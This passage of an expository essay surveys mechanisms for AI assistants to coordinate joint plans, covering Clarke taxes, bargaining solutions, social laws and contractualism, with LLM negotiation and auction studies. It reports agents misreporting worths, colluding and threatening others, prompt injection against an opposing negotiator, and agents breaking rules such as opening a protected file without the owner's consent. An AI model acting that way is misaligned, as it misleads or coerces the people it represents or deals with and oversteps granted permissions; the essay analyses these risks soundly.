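Agents can avoid the tax by colluding. If A and B each add 2 points to their reports for the train, it wins even when either one's report is left out, so neither is taxed and each saves 1.6 points. A and C could instead each add 10 points to their reports for the flight. The flight would win with 35 points, and it would still win without A's report or without C's, so neither would be taxed. A would get 7.0 instead of 5.2 and C would get 5.0 instead of 3.6, while B, which reported honestly, would have to take the flight. Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge that coalitions can manipulate the tax and leave the problem to future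 work.

### Do language-model agents report truthfully?

Even when honesty is an agent's best strategy, the agent has to recognise that it is. Researchers have tested this mostly with auctions. When the highest bidder wins a single item and pays the second-highest bid, the payment is a Clarke tax, because it equals the value the runner-up would have gained if the winner had not taken part. Each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it.

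Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran this auction with two fairly small models from Meta's Llama family. The item went to the right bidder every time with both models, so checking only who won would not have shown that they bid differently. With one model, the winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 trials. With the other, it was exactly truthful in only one of 30, and winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90.

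More capable models generally bid much more accurately. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, first tested four older models with items worth up to $49. All four underbid, by averages of $0.50 to $5.30. Most often, they bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible when winners pay their own bids but a mistake in this auction. In a newer group that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the average error was 3 cents.

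The researchers then reworded the same payment rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 still bid truthfully, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many cases it carefully worked out the best bid for the wrong kind of auction. A group that relies on the Clarke tax should therefore test its agents with the exact wording they will see.

Breaking the decision into steps helped the older models. Zhu and colleagues replaced the sealed bid with a rising price and asked each model only whether to stay in or leave. The average underbid of the worst of the four, Gemma 3 27B, fell from $5.30 to $0.30. This is encouraging for stepwise procedures, but it may not carry over to stepwise planning. In the auction, a bidder can see at each price that staying in is safe as long as the price is below its value. An agent voting on the next step of a plan can't see its tax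 as easily, because the tax depends on steps the group hasn't taken yet.

Models can also misreport their preferences when honesty would put them at a disadvantage. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank partners, such as schools, under several matching rules. Under deferred acceptance, a school holds its best applicants provisionally until everybody has a place, so an honest ranking can't hurt the applicant. The models ranked truthfully about 95% of the time in settings where human subjects had done so about 55% of the time. Under the Boston rule, where acceptances are final at once and a wasted first choice can leave an applicant worse off, the models often misreported, and those that did tended to get better places.

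This supports using a rule that rewards honesty rather than a plain vote on worths, where C gains by exaggerating. But the models did not always follow the incentives. Honesty is also the best policy under top trading cycles, a more complicated rule, yet Gemini's rate of truthful rankings was mostly between 70% and 90%. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the model may not have fully understood the rule or may have tried to be too clever.

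There is less evidence on voting itself. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a test of 600 small elections, half of which give the model a chance to gain by misreporting its preferences. A random ballot succeeds in about 22% of those, so a model would have to beat that figure to show strategic skill. They published the test without results for any language model and found no peer-reviewed measurements of the same behaviour.

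*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a more basic objection, arguing that the Clarke guarantee fails altogether for language models. The guarantee assumes that each agent has one true set of worths, but the same model can report incompatible rankings when its prompt changes. The objection is strong if the preferences are supposed to belong to the model, but for A, B and C they belong to the stakeholders. There is therefore still a right answer for the assistant to report, even if a change of prompt makes it report something else.

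Finding that answer is a separate task, which the auction and matching experiments left out by giving each model its values or preferences in the prompt. A real assistant has to work them out from what its stakeholder says and does. If A overestimates how much its stakeholder cares about speed, it will honestly report the wrong numbers, and the tax won't correct them.

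## Third view: bargain over joint plans without a group preference

Group ranking and stepwise voting both involve adding up how much each agent values the options and following the total, but bargaining does not. Each agent compares a proposed plan with its disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The group needs only a plan that every agent prefers to its own disagreement point.

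Zlotkin and Rosenschein, who developed this view, argue that an agent with its own stakeholder would not generally accept less for itself just to raise the system's total. They therefore first require deals to be Pareto-efficient, and use the total only to choose among those that are.

### States, roles and costs

They call the setting a state oriented domain. It consists of world states, agents, joint plans and a cost for each agent's role (its part in a plan). An agent's goal is the set of final states it would accept, and a goal cannot be partly achieved.

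Actions in these domains have side effects that can help or hurt the other agent. The couple with one car get in each other's way on workdays, but at the weekend the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and his wife wants to drive to a baseball game. When she leaves, he can use the garage without having to move the car himself.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein first measure an agent's utility from a deal as the effort it would need to reach its goal alone minus the effort its role in the joint plan takes. Suppose two agents could reach either of two states that suit them both. Reaching the first requires one agent to spend 6 units of effort and the other 3, while reaching the second requires 5 from each. The equal split looks fairer, but it takes one more unit in total. If the agents choose the first state and toss a coin for the roles, each spends 4.5 units on average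 instead of 5.

This lottery depends on strong assumptions. Each role must be equally burdensome whoever performs it, the agents must care only about expected utility, and the loser must keep its word. Zlotkin and Rosenschein make all three assumptions and mostly consider only two agents. With three agents, two could make a deal and leave out the third, although A, B and C can't do that when all of them have to share a vehicle.

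### When agents help or hinder each other

Three small blocks-world examples show how much the agents' situation can vary. Picking up a block costs 1, and so does putting it down. A white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2.

In a cooperative encounter, both agents are better off for having met. For example, suppose Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and Agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent would need four operations to reach its goal alone, because the other block is in the way. Together, they need only two operations each, because each agent lifts one block and puts it down where the other block was.

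In a compromise encounter, each agent would rather have the table to itself. Agent 1 now wants the white block in slot 2 and Agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, each on top of another block. Alone, each agent would use the other's block as a base, which takes two operations. To satisfy both goals, they have to bring over two grey blocks as bases, which takes eight operations, divided into a role of two operations and a role of six.

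By the first measure of utility, the agents would refuse this deal, since between them they would do twice the work. But then neither would reach its goal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore change the baseline to the goal's worth, which they define as the most an agent would pay to achieve it:

utility of a deal = worth of the goal − expected cost of the agent's role

A deal is then possible exactly when, for some plan that achieves both goals, the two worths add up to at least the plan's total cost and the smaller worth is at least the cost of the easier role. If Agent 1's goal is worth 3 and Agent 2's is worth 6, their total of 9 exceeds the cost of 8 by 1. The agents can split this surplus equally with a lottery that gives Agent 1 the easier role seven times out of eight. Agent 1's expected cost is then 2.5, and Agent 2's is 5.5.

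In a conflict encounter, no plan can satisfy both agents. For example, Agent 1 may want the white block on the black one while Agent 2 wants the black block on the white one. The agents can toss a coin and let the winner achieve its goal. They could also negotiate over the odds, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein judge a bargain by the product of the agents' expected utilities, which is always highest at even odds, however much more one agent stands to gain. An agent whose goal is already met would let the negotiation fail rather than risk the toss.

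The trip is a less extreme case because every stakeholder gets something out of every option. Booking takes a software assistant almost no effort, so each option's utility is simply its worth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's separate work on "worth oriented domains" covers goals that agents can partly achieve.

### Cooperating first and tossing a coin later

Agents with conflicting goals may still have work in common. Suppose one wants a block moved to slot 1 and the other wants it in slot 3, but both also want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 4. Each goal is worth 12. One agent working alone would need 8 operations to reverse the stack and 2 to move the block.

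If they toss the coin at once, each has an even chance of gaining 12 − 10 = 2, for an expected utility of 1. If they first reverse the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and only then toss the coin, each has an even chance of gaining 12 − 2 = 10, less the 2 it has already spent. That gives an expected utility of 3. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein's text gives 4, but that leaves out what the loser spent on the stack. Their own formula gives 3.)

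They call this a semi-cooperative deal. It specifies an intermediate state, a joint plan for reaching it, and the odds of the coin toss that follows. A, B and C could similarly agree on the date, the hotel and the passengers' details, and leave only the vehicle to chance.

Such a deal can also attract agents that could both have succeeded. Suppose each goal is worth 26 and a joint plan achieves both with an average of 24 units of work per agent, for a gain of 2 each. The agents could instead do the easy shared work, which takes 4 units each, and toss a coin to decide which of them goes on to achieve its goal. The winner does another 10 units and gains 12, while the other agent loses 4, so each expects to gain 4. The gamble doubles the expected gain but guarantees that one of them fails. This happens only when the goals are worth barely more than the work they take, but a stakeholder might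 want to know before the assistant takes the gamble.

### When worths are private

In the compromise encounter, the agent that cared more about its goal did more of the work. This gives agents a reason to understate how much they care. If Agent 2 says its goal is worth 5.2 when it is worth 6, the agents appear to have a total gain of only 0.2 to share. Agent 2's expected cost falls from 5.5 to 5.1, and its real gain rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

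If both agents try this, they can lose the deal. Claims of 2.5 and 5.4 add up to 7.9, which is less than the cost of 8, although the true worths would cover it.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied two mechanisms for agents that know each other's goals but not how much those goals are worth to each other. In both, agents declare these worths before negotiating, and the declarations become the baseline for calculating utility. They found that the "strict" mechanism was more stable, meaning agents had less reason to depart from the recommended strategy, while the "tolerant" mechanism was more efficient.

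The blocks example shows why these aims conflict. If the talks ended whenever the declared worths fell short, understating would be risky, but the agents would also lose deals they both wanted. Giving them another chance would save those deals but make understating safer. The Clarke tax avoids this conflict by charging agents for their influence, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that their agents have no money.

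### The Nash bargaining solution

Several deals may beat no deal for everybody, as all three ways of travelling do if the alternative is to miss the meeting. The agents then need some way to choose among them. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed conditions that a fair choice should meet:

1. No agent gets less than it would without an agreement.
2. The deal is Pareto-efficient.
3. If the agents' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
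4. The choice does not depend on the units in which an agent measures its utility, or on where its scale starts.
5. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies them all. The agents choose the deal with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point. For the trip, with *d* for an agent's disagreement point, that means making this as large as possible:

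(*u*(A) − *d*(A)) × (*u*(B) − *d*(B)) × (*u*(C) − *d*(C))

Suppose nobody attends the meeting without an agreement, and this is worth 0 to everyone. The train's product is 6.8 × 7.6 × 3.6 = 186.0. Now suppose the colleagues could instead join by video, which is worth 3 to each. The train's product becomes 3.8 × 4.6 × 0.6 = 10.5, and the car's product is now higher.

| Worth of no deal | Flight | Train | Car | Winner |
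|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 105.0 | 186.0 | 167.8 | Train |
| 3 for everyone | 0 | 10.5 | 12.7 | Car |

The train has the highest sum of worths in both cases. The plan with the highest product changes because the product depends on proportional gains. With the video call available, the train leaves C only 0.6 better off than staying at home. Switching to the car multiplies C's gain by more than seven, which outweighs cutting A's gain to about a third and B's to about half. The flight's product drops to zero because the flight would leave B no better off than the video call. The car's product overtakes the train's when the fallback is worth about 2.5 to everyone.

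The fourth condition addresses a problem with the vote. When C's employer put twice as much money on each point, the plan with the highest sum changed from the train to the car. Doubling C's worths and its disagreement point doubles all three products, so it can't change which is highest. The agents therefore don't have to decide whether a point for A is as much benefit as a point for C. Adding a second, identical flight wouldn't affect them either, although it distorted the Borda scores of a learned group preference.

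Nash's proof assumes that the agents can reach a continuous range of deals, which lotteries make possible. If the colleagues accept a lottery, their best deal is a 64% chance of the train and a 36% chance of the car. Its expected worth is about 5.9 to A, 6.8 to B and 5.0 to C, with a product of 198.3. When the fallback rises to 3, the chance of the train falls only to 54%. The table switches suddenly from train to car because the colleagues there have to pick one vehicle outright.

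The products may amount to a group ranking, but a narrower sort, since they apply only for a given disagreement point. Some theorists argue that any group that reaches an efficient bargain acts as if it had weights.

### The main rival to Nash's rule

Nash's fifth condition has drawn the most criticism because it lets the agents ignore how well each of them might have done. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with monotonicity, a condition that Nash's rule can break. Monotonicity requires that if the possible deals improve so that one agent could gain more at every level of gain for the other, that agent does not end up with less.

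Their solution gives every agent the same fraction of its best possible gain. No single way of travelling does this for A, B and C, but the agents can look for the option that gives the worst-off agent the largest fraction. With a disagreement point of 0, the fractions are:

| | A | B | C | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 100% | 39% | 68% | 39% |
| Train | 97% | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| Car | 60% | 71% | 100% | 60% |

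This rule picks the car, while Nash's rule picks the train. Under Nash's rule, A's and B's large gains from the train can make up for C's poor result, but this rule rejects the train because of C's 49%.

The agents can equalise the fractions exactly by using a lottery. An 11% chance of the flight, 36% of the train and 53% of the car gives each agent about 78% of its best result. That seems fair, but it leaves an 11% chance that B has to fly. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved their result for two agents. With three or more, equalising the fractions can rule out a plan that would be better for some agents and worse for none, although that does not happen on this trip.

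Under their rule, an agent can also gain by exaggerating what it is giving up, because each fraction depends on the agent's favourite option, even when nobody expects to choose it. Misreporting can work under Nash's rule too. If C claims that the train is worth 3.2 to it instead of 3.6, the train's product drops to 165.4 and the car wins.

### Outside options and threats

A fallback worth 3 to everyone changed the result, and a slightly better fallback for one agent can do the same. Suppose A and B have no alternative to the trip, while C's stakeholder could phone in, which is worth 1 to C. The train's product falls to 134.4 and the car's to 145.2, so the option to phone in gets C its favourite, the car.

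Critics object that this rewards whoever needs the agreement least, which is often whoever already has the most. Language-model agents show the pattern too. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers paid higher prices and reached fewer agreements in markets with a monopoly seller, whichever model they ran on.

Threats make the objection stronger. Suppose everybody's fallback is the video call, so the car wins, but the call runs on A's account. A could threaten to cut C off if the talks fail. C's disagreement point then falls from 3 to 0, the train's product rises to 62.9, compared with 21.3 for the car, and A's stakeholder travels by train. A gains 2.6 points only by making a threat. Threatening to make C's connection slightly worse would have been enough, because the result changes once the value of C's fallback drops below about 2.85.

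Defenders of bargaining can reply that outside options affect whether agents stick to a plan, even if the rule ignores those options. If phoning in were worth 4 to C's stakeholder, the sum would still favour the train, but C would have no reason to board it because the train is worth only 3.6 to its stakeholder. The group would have chosen a plan that C would abandon unless something forced it to stay.

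That explains why a deal must beat each agent's alternative, but not why an agent should get a better deal for having an alternative that is worse than every deal on the table. Some game theorists, including Ken Binmore, have argued that such an alternative shouldn't improve the agent's deal. C would be foolish to leave a train worth 3.6 for a phone call worth 1, so the others can ignore its threat to leave. On this view, an outside option only rules out deals that are worse than it, so C would still end up with the train. The fallback belongs in Nash's formula when the talks might collapse without anyone choosing to leave, for example because a booking deadline passes.

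The same reasoning weakens threats that would hurt the agent making them, but A loses nothing by cutting C's connection, so the protocol's designers have to deal with that kind of threat. Under Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rule for conflicts, the world stays in its initial state if the talks fail, which leaves no room for punishment. But the rule needs enforcing, and their assumption that agents always keep their public commitments could make matters worse. It makes agents excellent partners in a deal, but it also means that everybody has to believe their threats. A protocol that relies on such commitments should probably allow agents to commit only to their part of a plan.

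### How language-model agents bargain

Current models can negotiate well. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built from business-school negotiation cases, found that several AI agents matched or exceeded top business-school students. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max took turns as buyer and seller, and all 1,440 negotiations between models from different companies ended in agreement.

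When GPT-5.2 negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got only 37.9% of the gains, although both sides were equally skilled. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that a model's advantage depends on its opponent. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (December 2026) reported on a Yale study of which of five leading models does best when two agents bargain, and why. Yale's announcement did not name the models or the winner.

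Conceding little wins better terms but can lose the deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measured this tradeoff with models that are now fairly old. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded little and kept 72.6% of the gains, but it had the lowest agreement rate, 91.7%. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most and kept only 24.3% of the gains.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment at MIT, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They held a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes got strong terms but were more likely to reach an impasse. Prompt injection,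 which means inserting instructions to the other side's model into the conversation, could also be highly effective. Bargaining theory doesn't account for this tactic. It justifies a deal only on the grounds that each agent prefers it to no deal, and an agent that accepts because its opponent has hijacked it hasn't shown that preference.

Stubborn opponents are still difficult for general-purpose models. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested AI buyers against a seller with an unyielding persona. GPT-5.4 reached a deal in 6.64% of cases, while a much smaller model that the researchers trained to negotiate did so in 40.04%. The trained model's average reward was positive, which suggests it wasn't reaching deals simply by overpaying.

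Nash's solution depends only on the worths and the disagreement point, so a better negotiator should not get a better deal, but in open haggling one evidently can. Agents that want Nash's result would do better to report their worths and let the protocol compute the product. Zlotkin and Rosenschein similarly expect designers to build maximising the product into the mechanism, so that the agents don't have to achieve it by arguing. However, this again gives the agents a reason to misreport their worths.

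### What an assistant knows about its stakeholder

An assistant can also misreport by accident. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their reading. A Claude agent then traded on each person's behalf with other people's agents on an open floor. *Project Swap* was a more controlled sequel to *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings over Slack.

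Each participant also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could compare that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. But it also means that the discordance between an agent and the person it represented was 0.39, compared with 0.67 between any two of the three travellers.

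Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. On the trip, if C's assistant put the train at 3.2 instead of 3.6 by an honest mistake, the group would take the car, just as it would if C had lied.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did, so a stakeholder with a weaker model can't count on making up for it by telling the assistant to be tough. Like the disagreement point, model quality appears to be a source of unequal bargaining power that has nothing to do with anyone's values.

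### Training agents to settle conflicts of value

Most of these experiments concern prices, where both sides at least have the same understanding of money. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a model on conflicts between values. They generated 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator, and 25 pairs of opposing personas. One pair sets minimising cost against maximising quality, and another sets strict protocol against improvisation.

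In each training round, the model took one persona and a frozen copy of it took the other. They had up to seven turns to agree on a concrete course of action, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether they had. GPT-4o-mini then scored a summary of their solution from 0 to 5, with failed negotiations scoring 0. The model played eight versions of each negotiation. Training made the turns from the higher-scoring versions more likely, so it rewarded how the model negotiated rather than how well it wrote the summary.

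The researchers compared the model trained to negotiate with the original, Qwen3-14B, and with a version trained on open-ended questions without negotiation. The tests included 100 new conflicts with new personas. GPT-5.2 judged the answers in pairs, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer in both orders. The negotiating model was substantially better at resolving conflicts and kept its general language abilities. Training without negotiation could make a model worse at resolving conflicts than the original, because it then gave abstract answers that were faithful to its values but didn't resolve the conflict.

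This is encouraging evidence that models can learn to reach agreement across opposed values, but the training in effect gave the agents a shared objective, which bargaining is supposed to do without. The judge scored solutions on "Collective Agency", a single standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, rather than on how well they served either persona. The prompts also told both agents to advance Collective Agency alongside their own persona's aims.

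Failure to agree also always scored 0, so the model never had a reason to walk away. Agents trained this way would easily get A, B and C into one vehicle. But if phoning in were worth 4 to C's stakeholder, C's assistant would need to turn down the train, which this training would not teach it to do.

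## Fourth view: agree on rules of conduct instead of a ranking

In the fourth view, the agents agree on what each of them may do, even though their stakeholders disagree about which world state is best. Each agent then pursues its own stakeholder's aims within those limits. Similarly, drivers can share a road without agreeing on where everybody should go, as long as they agree on which side to drive on.

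### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz call such limits social laws. One of their examples was a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a new Stanford building, where members of the department would each program their own. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and without shared rules the robots might have to negotiate at every step. With a social law, the designers set some restrictions in advance, and every programmer obeys them and relies on the others to do the same.

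They tried this on a grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. Robots receive new destinations at random times and must never occupy the same square. The simplest law sends every robot round the same winding loop through all the squares. The robots never collide and don't need sensors, but on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it has to make 9,999 moves.

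A better law adds a coarser grid of main roads over the first. Neighbouring main roads run one-way in opposite directions, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first. Stricter rules apply in the blocks between the roads, and robots now have to sense others on adjacent squares. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law also prevents every collision. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a journey that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. A journey of *n* steps can take up to about three times as long, but the robots still plan their own routes between destinations.

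In their general model, a social law lists actions and the conditions that make each one illegal. The designers pick out "focal" states, which an agent may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if an agent can get from any focal state to any other by a legal plan that works whatever the other law-abiding agents do. The law must restrict agents enough to stop them from blocking each other's plans, but still leave each agent a legal plan. A ban on all movement, for example, would prevent collisions but also keep agents from reaching their destinations.

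Finding a useful law is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed law quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a route for an agent. At each step the agent has several ways forward, and each works only if the law forbids a particular other action. These requirements can conflict between steps, so finding a law that leaves the whole route open amounts to solving the puzzle. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state splits into a few components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each one. Designers also have to solve it only once, before the agents start. Richer models can be much harder, and *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) cites some that take more than exponential time to solve.

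All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys the rules, which is a bigger assumption for language models than for the robots. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares the older social laws with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. The older laws were machine-readable, and monitoring agents could enforce them with fines or exclusion. An instruction to respect users' privacy works like a social law, but the model has to interpret it before it can obey it.

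### Rules for the trip

The three assistants could easily adopt some rules of this kind without a group ranking. One rule could let each traveller decide alone how to get from home to the airport, station or car. Another could stop the assistants from paying for anything until all three had confirmed the same option, so the colleagues wouldn't end up with two plane tickets and a hire car.

The shared part of the trip is harder, because all three have to travel together, but a rule can still narrow the choice. Suppose any traveller may veto an option that scores below 3 on low cost. C vetoes the train, and B and C then outvote A to choose the car over the flight. Majority voting, which had no winner among three options, works once only two are left. As under Nash's rule, nobody has to compare A's points with C's.

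### The contractualist alternative

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton defend using rules on a much larger scale. They reject the idea that an AI system serving many people should infer everyone's preferences and maximise their total satisfaction.

One of their objections is that the preferences people report may not be the ones that matter. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up the answers measures enjoyment but doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

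They also argue that comparing people's utilities needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. Maximising the total for all of humanity would be computationally intractable, and no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. Scale is hardly a problem for three assistants with nine numbers to add up, but comparison still is, because their worths have no common unit.

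Their alternative is to align each system with standards that its stakeholders negotiate for its role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would serve its user without harming others. They call this approach contractualist, after theories that justify rules by agreement. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, a rule must be one that nobody could reasonably reject.

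If the parties can't agree, an AI system could follow the rules they would hypothetically agree to. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) models this as an exchange of arguments, under Scanlon's requirement that the reasons for rejecting a rule be personal, individual and generic. Roughly, a reason must concern the rule's effect on somebody, be weighed separately from other people's reasons, and apply to anyone in the same position.

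Under these requirements, A and B couldn't combine their gains from the train to outweigh C's objection to paying for it, as they do in the group total of 18. But B might fare badly too, because B's complaint about the flight concerns emissions in general, which on a strict reading isn't a personal reason. A test designed to protect individuals may give little weight to a stakeholder who cares mostly about something else.

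### When to make an exception

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat rules as stored agreements. Working out what everybody would accept takes a lot of effort, so an agent should follow a rule in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation in unusual or high-stakes ones. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 p.m., but the reason for the ban disappears if all the neighbours have agreed to a New Year's Eve party.

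They tested this on 240 decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner is out of reach. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did poorly on that half and well on the other. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both halves but produced the most text. Models told to choose a method first fell in between.

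The researchers set the correct answers by asking what a simulated bargain would recommend, which gave the bargaining method an advantage. The experiment also doesn't show that agents should make such exceptions in practice. The rule exists partly to prevent an agent from wrongly imagining the owner's consent and opening a private file without permission.

Their formal version reintroduces utilities. It scores an agreement by its Nash product minus a penalty for the computation used to find it, so the agents' units matter again. Doubling C's worths and fallback doubles the product but leaves the penalty unchanged, which makes a long simulation look more worthwhile. Levine and colleagues say that much of their account would also work with other standards, including reasonable rejection.

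Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also object that people with bad values can negotiate bad rules. Where bribery is normal, for instance, the parties might agree that their assistants should arrange bribes. They propose requiring AI systems to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, whatever the parties negotiate. Their objection is a good reason to limit what the parties may agree to, but these requirements are themselves rules of conduct, so the dispute is mainly about who gets to write the rules.

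### Sen's liberal paradox

Even reasonable rules about who decides what can lead to a result that nobody wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His theorem considers three conditions on how a group forms its preferences:

1. The procedure works for any rankings the members may have.
2. If every member prefers X to Y, so does the group.
3. At least two members each have a pair of options over which their own preference settles the group's.

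No procedure can meet all three and always leave the group with a best option.

Sen's example has two people, one prudish and one lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would like to read it, but would rather make the prude read it.

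| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd one reads it |
| The lewd one | The prude reads it | The lewd one reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the prude and the lewd one may each decide whether to read the book. The prude would choose not to read it, so the group must rank "nobody" above "the prude". The lewd one would choose to read it, so the group must also rank "the lewd one" above "nobody". But both of them rank "the prude" above "the lewd one", so the group must too. The group's preferences then form a cycle, so whichever option it picks, it prefers another.

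A and B are in the same position if C stays at home. From best to worst, A ranks the options flight, train, car, and B ranks them train, car, flight. Suppose A's traveller has a bad back and gets the final say between the flight and the train, while B's traveller hates flying and gets the final say between the flight and the car. A rejects the train because it prefers the flight, and B rejects the flight because it prefers the car. That leaves the car, which both rank below the train.

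This covers the case where the two pairs share one option. Geist (2009), in a lecture also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, shows that the problem also arises in the other two cases. If both people control the same pair, their choices contradict each other whenever they disagree, and if the pairs share no options, four options form a similar circle.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights limit what people may do rather than rank states of the world. Social laws work the same way. This removes the contradiction, because there is no group ranking that could be circular. But it doesn't guarantee a good result, and A and B could still end up in the car.

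The order of decisions can help. If A has to choose first between the flight and the train, and B may then replace the flight with the car, A can see that choosing the flight means driving, so A takes the train. But the order doesn't always help, as an example from Allan Gibbard shows. Alice would rather paint her house blue than red, and Bob would rather paint his green than yellow, but each cares more that the other's house is the color its owner likes less. So both prefer red and yellow to blue and green. Whoever paints first, they get blue and green unless they can make a binding agreement.

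Gibbard's solution was to let people give up a right when using it would hurt them. If A gives up its right to choose between the flight and the train, the group takes the train and A gains 2.6 points. A would still prefer to fly, though, so B needs to know that A won't reclaim the right later. Rules of conduct therefore work better when agents can also bargain over them.

Another response is to ignore preferences about other people's private affairs, such as the prude's views on what the lewd person reads. That seems right for the book, but it won't help much with joint plans. If B has to be on the flight, B's dislike of it is also about B's own affairs.

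### Choosing the rules

The cost veto gave C its favourite option, so A and B might reasonably ask why the veto should be based on cost. The same cut-off of 3 could apply to emissions or speed instead. Each version removes one option and leaves a majority vote between the other two.

| Veto on scores below 3 for | Removes | Majority chooses | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
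| Speed | Car | Flight | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Emissions | Flight | Train | 6.8 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Cost | Train | Car | 4.2 | 5.4 | 7.4 |

Choosing a rule is now the same as choosing a vehicle. A wants the speed veto, B the emissions veto and C the cost veto, and a majority vote on the rules produces the same cycle as a vote on the options. Adopting all three vetoes would rule out every vehicle, so the colleagues could not travel.

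The problem also appears in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026), which extends formal work on social laws to settings with chance and rewards. Each agent plans as if the others were doing nothing in particular. A law is α-robust if every agent then gets at least a fraction α of the reward it planned for. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour makes plans reliable but slow, so α is high and the planned reward is low. A looser law might give agents more reward on average, but they would get less than they planned for more often.

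Different laws can give different agents their highest guarantee, which is α times the planned reward. Fernandez and colleagues leave the choice of law to a "legislator" who balances welfare, fairness and other aims. Montes and Sierra likewise make the system's designer responsible for the norms. If the designer picks the norms that score best on the group's values, as Sierra's model allows, the group needs an aggregated preference before it can have any rules.

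The objection is weaker when having some rule matters more than which rule it is. Fernandez and colleagues describe two robots that have to swap opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Without a rule, neither can guarantee itself any reward, because the other might crash into it. If both may move only clockwise, each gets its full reward of 1. An anticlockwise rule would work just as well, so the robots don't need a theory of value to choose between them.

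When rules favour somebody, a common reply is to choose among them as Harsanyi's impartial judge would, before anyone knows who will benefit. Each assistant would then expect 6.0 from the emissions veto, about 5.7 from the cost veto and 5.0 from the speed veto, so all three would choose the emissions veto. But these figures are the group totals of 18, 17 and 15 divided by three, so the assistants would be choosing a rule by using the sum that the rule was supposed to replace.

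Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect agreement on norms to be far easier than agreement on one scale for all consequences. They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible for broad standards such as honesty, which people can support for different reasons. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that reasonable people also disagree about which norms should bind AI systems, and about how to find out. In their account, producing a norm means identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and aggregating them, which seems very similar to filling in the fourth row.

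Steingrüber and Baum consider whether a democratic procedure could justify rules that nobody can prove correct. A might accept the cost veto because the colleagues chose it fairly, even though A would have chosen a different rule. Steingrüber and Baum find serious difficulties with this defence and lean towards combining public participation with expert judgment. The colleagues would still have to agree on what counts as a fair procedure, but that might be easier than agreeing on the train.

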